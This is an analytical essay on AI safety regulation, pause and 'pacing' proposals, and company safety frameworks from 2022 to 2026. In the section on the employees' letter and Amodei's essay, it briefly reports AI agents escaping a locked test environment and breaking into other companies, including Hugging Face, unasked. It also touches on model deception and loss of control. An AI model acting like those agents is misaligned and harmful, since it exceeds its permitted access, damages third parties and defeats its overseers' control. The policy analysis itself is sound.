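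Kraus attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, but also cites competition with China, lobbying and AI's commercial success. France is his best evidence that Trump was not the only cause. In 2022, France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, it was opposing such rules along with Germany and Italy. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The timing suggests that France wanted to protect a domestic company, but doesn't prove it. Some governments may have signed the 2025 statement merely to avoid another quarrel with Washington.

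In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri gathered speeches, congressional hearings and the advice that AI companies sent to the White House in March 2025. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view he found in them that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He found it in both American parties, in industry and, in a narrower form, in China. In 2023, the Chinese government dropped a plan to license all generative AI in advance but kept security assessments and political controls.

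The quotations show that the argument is common, but not how common, because Abiri picked statements that fit and did not count the rest. They also cannot show whether the speakers believed what they said, because a company that wants fewer rules for commercial reasons could send the White House the same letter as one that fears China.

Abiri also argues that skipping safety work gains a country little. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, so a lead gained that way might vanish within months. But someone who worries about China and thinks even a few months' lead is valuable could use the same figures to argue for hurrying, since a short delay could erase a narrow lead.

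### What companies and advocates said

In the submissions that Abiri quotes, the companies mostly warned that rules would slow them down, which is different from claiming that safety would not. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in exchange for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills before state legislatures. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Both were willing to work with the government on security but objected to rules that others could enforce. A company could hold that view and still be willing to delay a model voluntarily.

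Abiri himself goes further than the companies in promising that safety will not slow progress. He writes that well-designed regulation "consistently enhances rather than hinders technological progress", and that if oversight can be designed this way, there is "no tragic trade-off at all". He is arguing for regulation, and the claim may persuade readers who care about speed. But readers who accept it will expect good rules to speed up AI development, which gives them a reason to reject any rule that delays it.

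In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why "many safety advocates (including Anthropic)" had campaigned only for modest measures, such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports, and data on AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that these measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible", because policymakers who looked at what AI could then do saw something like a new consumer app, and few were interested in stricter rules.

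This sounds like tactical silence, with the advocates asking for what they could get while thinking more was necessary. Amodei gives another reason. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He had written two public letters about SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, and had mixed feelings about it for this reason. He expected transparency to produce the evidence for a better law later.

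Someone could hold either reason and still believe that safety takes time. In the same essay, Amodei writes that every new technology presents "a dilemma between innovation and safety", and that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation. He was writing with hindsight, when it was convenient to have seen the danger early, and he runs a company that any strict law would bind. Still, his account is more consistent with silence about delay than with a sincere promise that there would be none, and some of the silence came from honest uncertainty.

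Someone who has only kept quiet about delay has less to take back later than someone who has ruled it out. Amodei started with transparency but was still able to ask later for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other dangers worse. The government could then block a model's release.

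But the transparency laws may not have done much to make the larger request possible. Amodei credits the change in mood mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and businesses in the spring of 2026. If he is right, policymakers became willing to act mainly out of fear. The laws may have helped them know what to ask for, which is a smaller benefit than supporters hoped for.

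### How much time safety rules take

A transparency law costs a large AI company very little. SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If one of them hired 20 people at $500,000 a year each to work only on compliance, it would spend $10 million a year. That is about 2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. This estimate is probably too high, because the leading companies were already voluntarily publishing most of what the law requires.

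Official cost estimates for broader rules are proportionally higher. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking the system, a total of 5% to 9% of its value. These estimates are for products such as recruitment software, and they measure only financial cost, which a rich company can pay without delaying its work.

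Amodei worries about wasted effort, which neither calculation includes. He thinks a company given a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95% of its compliance effort into things that hardly matter and miss some of the biggest risks. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own safety framework, though the company can rewrite that framework itself. The same few experts may write the reports and run the tests, so a poorly designed transparency law might slow safety work more than model development.

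Abiri's evidence that regulation can save time is weak. He reports that 67% of companies in a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that its voluntary risk framework streamlined their internal reviews. His reference leads only to a general page about the framework, so the figure deserves little weight. He also cites a British scheme that let financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision, after which they raised 15% more funding. That figure doesn't show how long the supervision took.

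Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they finished a compulsory security assessment. Abiri rightly cites this as evidence that Chinese companies don't develop AI free of rules, but it also shows that a government review can delay a product. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies and officials had settled on standard paperwork, so the first review under a new system may be a poor guide to how long later ones take.

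| Measure | What it can hold up | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and model reports (SB 53) | A launch, if the report is late | No set wait |
| Government access under the US order of June 2026 | Early release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, voluntary |
| China's review of ERNIE Bot | Public release | About six months |
| China's later reviews of most leading models | Public release | Weeks |
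| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Using a new model to build its successors | 60 to 90 days at first |

The promise is true of the laws for which politicians have mostly made it. Newsom could fairly say that SB 53 would let the industry thrive. The promise becomes false when people apply it to measures further down the table, and people who have heard only about reporting requirements have no reason to expect them. But most of these measures apply to the release of models, as Amodei's aviation-style proposal would, so they may not slow a company's own research.

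### An order against licensing, and a ban ten days later

In the spring of 2026, reviewing AI models before release gained supporters inside the Trump administration. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, but he called off the signing hours beforehand over concerns that the order could slow American companies racing against China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says the decision reportedly followed calls from technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks.

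Trump signed a narrower version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. In it, he said America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The limit was reportedly 90 days in a leaked draft.

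Of all the episodes here, this one comes closest to showing that talk about speed shortened a safety measure. People objected that a review would slow American companies, and the review shrank by two-thirds. But this doesn't show that a promise caused the cut. Sacks and the others may have reminded Trump of his pledges to keep government from hindering AI, or they may have just told him that 90 days was too long. A president who had made no such pledges but feared losing to China might have made the same cut. Because the review was voluntary, nobody can say how much delay the longer version would have caused.

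The order also contained a specific promise, in Section 3(c), that nothing in that section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not offer them again until 1 July.

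Export controls normally keep foreigners from obtaining sensitive goods and technology. They can apply to a model offered to American customers because giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. As Lawfare explains, the department can also impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. A critique published by the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named both Anthropic models, and disputes whether the rules could extend that far.

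On a strict reading, the government did not break its word, because Section 3(c) limited only what officials could do under that section of the order, and the Commerce Department relied on a different law. This distinction would have done little to reassure a company that had taken the order as a promise against licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, argued that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory approval in practice. By then, OpenAI was also limiting access to its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

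A public commitment against licensing did not prevent a 19-day ban. This is evidence against a simple version of the worry about no-slowdown promises, that officials who have praised speed cannot then stop anything. But it is unclear whether safety was the reason for the ban. The government published neither the order to Anthropic nor its justification, according to an analysis by Just Security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic over their feud about military uses of Claude. If so, the episode shows that a government can go against its own rhetoric to hurt a company, but not whether it would do so because of a worrying test result.

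The promise may have affected how the government intervened more than whether it did. After disavowing licensing, the administration had no public standard for deciding which models were too dangerous, and no published way for a company to get a decision reversed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A transparent licensing system might have blocked the same models for the same 19 days, but Anthropic would have known why, and other companies could have prepared. Officials who prefer discretion might have avoided written standards anyway.

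The administration remained secretive after the ban ended. It reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

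The public language on safety and innovation barely changed. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He and six AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the launch to praise the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

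The Accord's measures fit the general promise that safety will not slow innovation, since a company can run audits and brief its board while training continues. A board could also choose to stop training, but that would be its own decision. The government's speeches and orders from 2025 and 2026 show a steady commitment to not interfering, but they leave out the one occasion when officials took a frontier model off the market.

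## The public dispute over pausing AI, 2022 to 2026

For years, many of the people most afraid of advanced AI did not publicly ask anyone to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described this reluctance from the inside. In her experience, people who feared that AI would kill everyone had "dismissed and ignored" strategies for slowing its progress. They would happily spend a decade trying to design a superintelligence of perfect goodness, but thought it delusional to try to persuade large numbers of people not to build a dangerous one.

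Grace was not sure that slowing AI was right, but she complained that people usually dismissed the idea with "of course not" and stopped thinking about it. They feared that a less careful country would win the race, or that criticism would discourage the most careful companies first. People who worried about AI were also often friends with the researchers advancing it and hoped those friends would make AI companies take safety seriously, so campaigning against their work felt like a betrayal. Grace agreed with another writer that there was a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.

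The wish to keep those friends resembles the case for a no-slowdown promise, because in both cases people avoid talking about delay so that those with power over AI keep listening. Grace noticed that people did discuss delay under gentler names. They talked about "differential progress" (moving effort from dangerous work to safer work) or about coordinating at a later stage, such as deployment. She wanted them to consider slowing AI directly "rather than wincing from that".

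She also thought restraint was more ordinary than they assumed. American drug regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year, and hardly anyone pursues human cloning. Restraint is harder for frontier AI than for cloning, because an AI company that holds back can lose customers to its rivals. As Grace acknowledged, she was describing only her own part of a large community. Her essay is good evidence that some worried people avoided the subject, but it could not show how everyone else would react if someone raised it.

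### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the labs could not agree on one quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit.

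The letter stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Companies could have kept selling and researching their existing models. Many people nevertheless remember the letter as a demand to stop AI.

Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, so any taboo Grace had found among her colleagues was not widespread. But no leading company paused. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw no effective way to pause without government involvement. Musk founded his own AI company the same year.

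That May, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They publicly acknowledged that their own product might kill everyone, but did not say that they should build it more slowly.

Thirty-seven of the experts who had signed the March letter explained their reasons in interviews and questionnaires. All believed that companies were developing and deploying advanced AI too fast, but many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about extinction. Some wanted to give cautious developers a public reason to hold back, while others hoped to hurry regulators or get the public's attention.

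These 37 people may not be typical of the other signatories, but their answers make it hard to treat the signatures as support for a six-month pause. Some experts signed a demand stronger than their own view, apparently because it was the available way to say that AI development was moving too fast.

Amodei (2026) came to think that such demands had done harm. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable. If he is right, asking for a pause too early can make a later one harder to get, which favors the gentler approach. But governments had other reasons to lose interest in safety, including a new American president and competition with China. Amodei also runs a company that a pause would have stopped.

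### Conditions for slowing down

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Bengio signed, as did fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The ban would have had no end date but covered only systems that did not yet exist, so a company could have kept improving its chatbots for some time. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

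Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that AI leaders at the January 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos thought slowing down would probably be better for everyone. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei agreed, but said that America's rivals were building the same technology about as fast and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if Chinese companies could not get the chips.

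This was a change from 2023, because neither man suggested that safety would take no time. Each said he would accept a delay if others did too, as people do when competition rather than an earlier promise keeps them from pausing. This is also easy to say when the others show no sign of agreeing. In the same year, Anthropic removed a pledge to stop unilaterally from its safety framework.

Anthropic set out its conditions for a pause in *When AI Builds Itself*, posted on 4 June 2026. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, and that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. It thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Fortune (2026) reports that the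 main condition was for several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. The stop also had to be verifiable. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls Anthropic the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's post as a revival of the 2023 campaign and disputes the idea that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises the question of self-interest, pointing out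 that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

The timing can support either view of Anthropic's sincerity. A company about to sell shares has good reason not to tell investors that it might stop work on its main product. But investors could also see that Anthropic was unlikely to stop soon, because Chinese labs would have to stop too. Anthropic gave up nothing that June by making the statement, though critics could hold the company to it if China ever agreed.

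### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,134 signatures on its first day and over 1,300 within a week. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow them all down together. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

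The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language.

Its timing was due in large part to an accident that OpenAI had revealed a week earlier. The company's agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

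The statement did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from outside the companies.

The letter's wording made this broad support possible. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the letter's choice of "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and its request for preparation rather than action. He thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, called "pace" a weasel word. He would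 have written that society might need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was truer but still preferred the one that more people would sign.

This is the earlier argument about no-slowdown promises, applied to stopping AI. The worried people whom Grace described in 2022 had avoided talk of slowing AI, and in their statement the employees avoided talk of stopping it. But the employees did not deny that a stop might be necessary, so a signatory could call for one a year later without retracting anything.

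Some signatories wanted more than the statement requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI there, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee signed but said he did not favour stopping. Some signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted less than it demanded, so neither list is a good measure of how many people favoured a pause.

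The signatories were also a small minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employed:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Most employees probably had less than a day to decide, so the low shares do not show that the rest disagreed. The names of several chief scientists matter more because these scientists help decide what their companies train.

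### Amodei's case for pacing

By early September, Pachocki was going further than the statement he had signed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

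Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Saturday, 12 September. He had changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, and in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

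He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive much, so studying them to make powerful AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, and they spent that time on alignment.

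This is a reasonable objection to pausing for laboratory research. But the 2023 letter also called for shared protocols and outside audits, and work on those could begin without a deceptive model. More than three years later, Amodei himself signed a statement saying that the world had no tools for slowing AI down together. Companies and governments might have started building those tools during a six-month pause in 2023. But they could have built them without a pause and did not, so the pause might have been wasted.

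Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
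3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself. Evaluators working inside the company may find a reason to delay a model, and without them a company could falsely claim to be pacing itself. The second and third steps would do most of the slowing, but neither is in Anthropic's power.

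Amodei's third step ranges from modest agreements to ambitious ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

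He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

The heads of the other leading companies answered the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time, and about an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details needed working through. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman also promised outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI.

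None of the people who endorsed the essay said how much slower they would go. Apart from the promises about evaluators, they could have kept their word without delaying anything.

### From an essay to a bill

At the end of November, Amodei turned the idea into five principles for American legislation. Lifland quotes most of them at length:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
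2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models, and companies could not refuse.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require what Anthropic had volunteered in September.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** The leading idea is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.
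5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

He would also let the government block a dangerous model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release. In June, he had asked only for power over releases. Officials would have to follow a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That phrase fairly describes how they had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market that summer.

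Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development, but in the same essay he proposed that a government agency should be able to stop a training run. The two positions are compatible because an agency can halt one company's model while everyone else continues. Still, a reader who knows only that he rejected a pause would not guess that he wants an agency to have that power.

Amodei gave three reasons against a general pause: democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason would no longer apply if China also agreed to stop, as Anthropic's June conditions required, but the other two would remain. In June the company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but now its chief executive was calling a pause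 undesirable. He may have meant only a pause under present conditions, though he did not say so.

### Should a company slow down alone?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued on that September Saturday that a slowdown would let China catch up. That evening he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

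Amodei largely accepts the point about China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and that going further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. But Sacks wants to keep the lead, whereas Amodei wants to use some of it for safety while restricting China's access to chips to make the lead last longer. President Trump sided with Sacks the next day. He said "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and that he wanted America to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins".

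Sacks's dare is a useful test, but failing it would not prove bad faith. A company that slows down alone may lose money and customers while its rivals build the same dangerous model a little later, so it can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. But companies can take small steps alone. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, and both companies did delay some work in 2026. The size of the slowdown therefore matters, and a company that says the danger is enormous but slows down by only a few days is giving little weight to its own warning.

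In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the companies choosing their own pace at all. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are effective because a government sent them and can impose heavy fines.

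Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earned a fifth of what the employees beside them did, he expected them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earned the same as those employees, he expected the money to come from people with a stake in the company. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

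The November principles answer part of this. They would make evaluators compulsory and give them government backing, but Congress has not passed the principles, and Karpf's question about pay remains. His wider complaint is harder to answer, because the draft rules still came from the head of a company they would govern. His argument gives a reason to distrust any company's assurance about how much delay safety requires, including an assurance that it requires none. It is not a case for speed, since someone can accept all of it and still want the slowdown.

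### Is slowing down enough?

Anton Leicht opposes stopping AI development because it would have to start again eventually, perhaps from a worse position. For example, if a two-year halt in America let less careful developers catch up, everyone could be in more danger when it ended than when it began. A slower pace keeps the careful companies in front while they learn, but this works only if they can learn fast enough.

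Eli Lifland thinks they cannot. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as America could without losing.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", and in September he thought a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he considers an international deal probably necessary. If the lead is only a matter of months, even Amodei's year or two may not fit within it, and his plan would then also depend on agreement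 with China, the step he expects to be hardest.

Neither man can prove his estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work will make AI turn out well. He suggests that Amodei has to assert this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set a good example. This is a fair warning about motive, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong. Lifland's plan also has a weakness. If America paused first and China did not follow, America would lose some of its lead before the negotiators had gained anything in return.

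Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. That is a serious problem for a bill about future dangers, though shortening the list of traits could fix it.

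In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's fourth principle is meant to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement, so Casar, who had supported the broader ban, and Amodei, whose company it would have stopped, were by then asking for overlapping things. The broader ban may also have made pacing easier to propose. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first was perhaps the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, with Sanders's pause as the extreme alternative. If so, the demands for a stop helped those asking for a slowdown, whereas Amodei blamed the demands of 2023 for a backlash.

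### From "no slowdown" to "no pause"

The norm that Grace described broke down in 2026. Altman had been a leading champion of faster AI, yet he called for pacing within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in and faced no obvious penalty for changing his mind. This counts against the idea that years of promoting speed keep someone from changing position, at least in what they say. But circumstances made the change unusually easy for him. A frightening accident had given everyone a reason to reconsider, and four rivals changed their positions on the same day, so none of them looked weaker than the others.

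Evidence of danger seems to have changed their minds much more than years of patient advocacy did. The moderate wording of the July statement probably also helped, because it let senior people at competing companies agree in public before any of them had to delay anything.

Reluctance to talk about stopping AI has partly replaced the earlier reluctance to talk about slowing it. The July signatories avoided the word "stopping", and Amodei assures readers in both of his essays that he does not mean stopping. Part of the no-slowdown promise also survives in his claim that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

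But "no pause" is a looser rule than "no slowdown" was. Employees of OpenAI discussed an indefinite ban under their own names, members of Congress proposed one, and Amodei wants a law that would let officials halt a training run. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, but he named no test result that would change that belief and nobody outside the company who could judge it.

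The new reluctance matters more if safety turns out to need a long delay. Someone at a frontier company who wants an extra two months to fix a model can now quote the chief executives in support, but the same executives are on record against stopping the whole industry for five years.

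## What company safety frameworks say about stopping

A safety framework is a better place to look for a promise to stop than a chief executive's essay, which commits the company to very little. Staff have to follow the framework, and outsiders can compare one version with the next.

### Stopping only if danger appears

Under an if-then commitment, when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the company can continue work if the chosen protections are ready. Otherwise, it is supposed to wait until they are.

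Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the idea of committing to pause under certain conditions and later joined Anthropic, liked it because people could support it even if they disagreed about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year can sign the same pledge as someone who expects it in 2060, since the second person thinks the pledge won't require a pause for decades. Karnofsky hoped many more people would agree to this than to an immediate pause, and expected their agreement to help produce regulation.

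From the start, METR suggested an escape clause that would let a company keep scaling if a more reckless rival was about to overtake it. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called these policies "pauses done right". He argued that a pause needs a condition for ending. If companies stop for six months without agreeing on what they have to achieve, they may start again with little changed. If a policy names the missing protection, everyone knows what has to happen before training resumes. Hubinger also thought companies could adopt such policies first and governments could then make them compulsory.

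Siméon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied that the AI companies' policies were "risk management done wrong". He argued that companies in older dangerous industries decide how much risk is tolerable, ideally as a probability of a given harm, and then show that their risk is below that level. The AI companies' policies listed abilities and protections but included no estimate of how likely a catastrophe would still be. He also disliked the name "responsible scaling", which implies that scaling can be responsible, and feared that governments would treat voluntary policies as a reason not to regulate.

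Hubinger's point about ending a pause is good, but it assumes that the company will not rewrite the condition when it is close to reaching it. Campos's numbers would have made a weak policy easier to spot, but the company could have rewritten them just as easily.

### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. It repeated the sentence in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote for the British government. In version 1.0 of the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) said more bluntly that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in that situation.

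The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to act and copy itself without human help.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed for tests that would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the estimates were right, a model that fell just short of a warning would still be below the danger point at the next test, after another fourfold increase. If a test triggered a warning and the protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model had already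 passed the danger point, staff would lock down access to it and senior executives would consider deleting it.

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause. It said it would not use the excuse that other companies' models were already just as dangerous. It could imagine substantially loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

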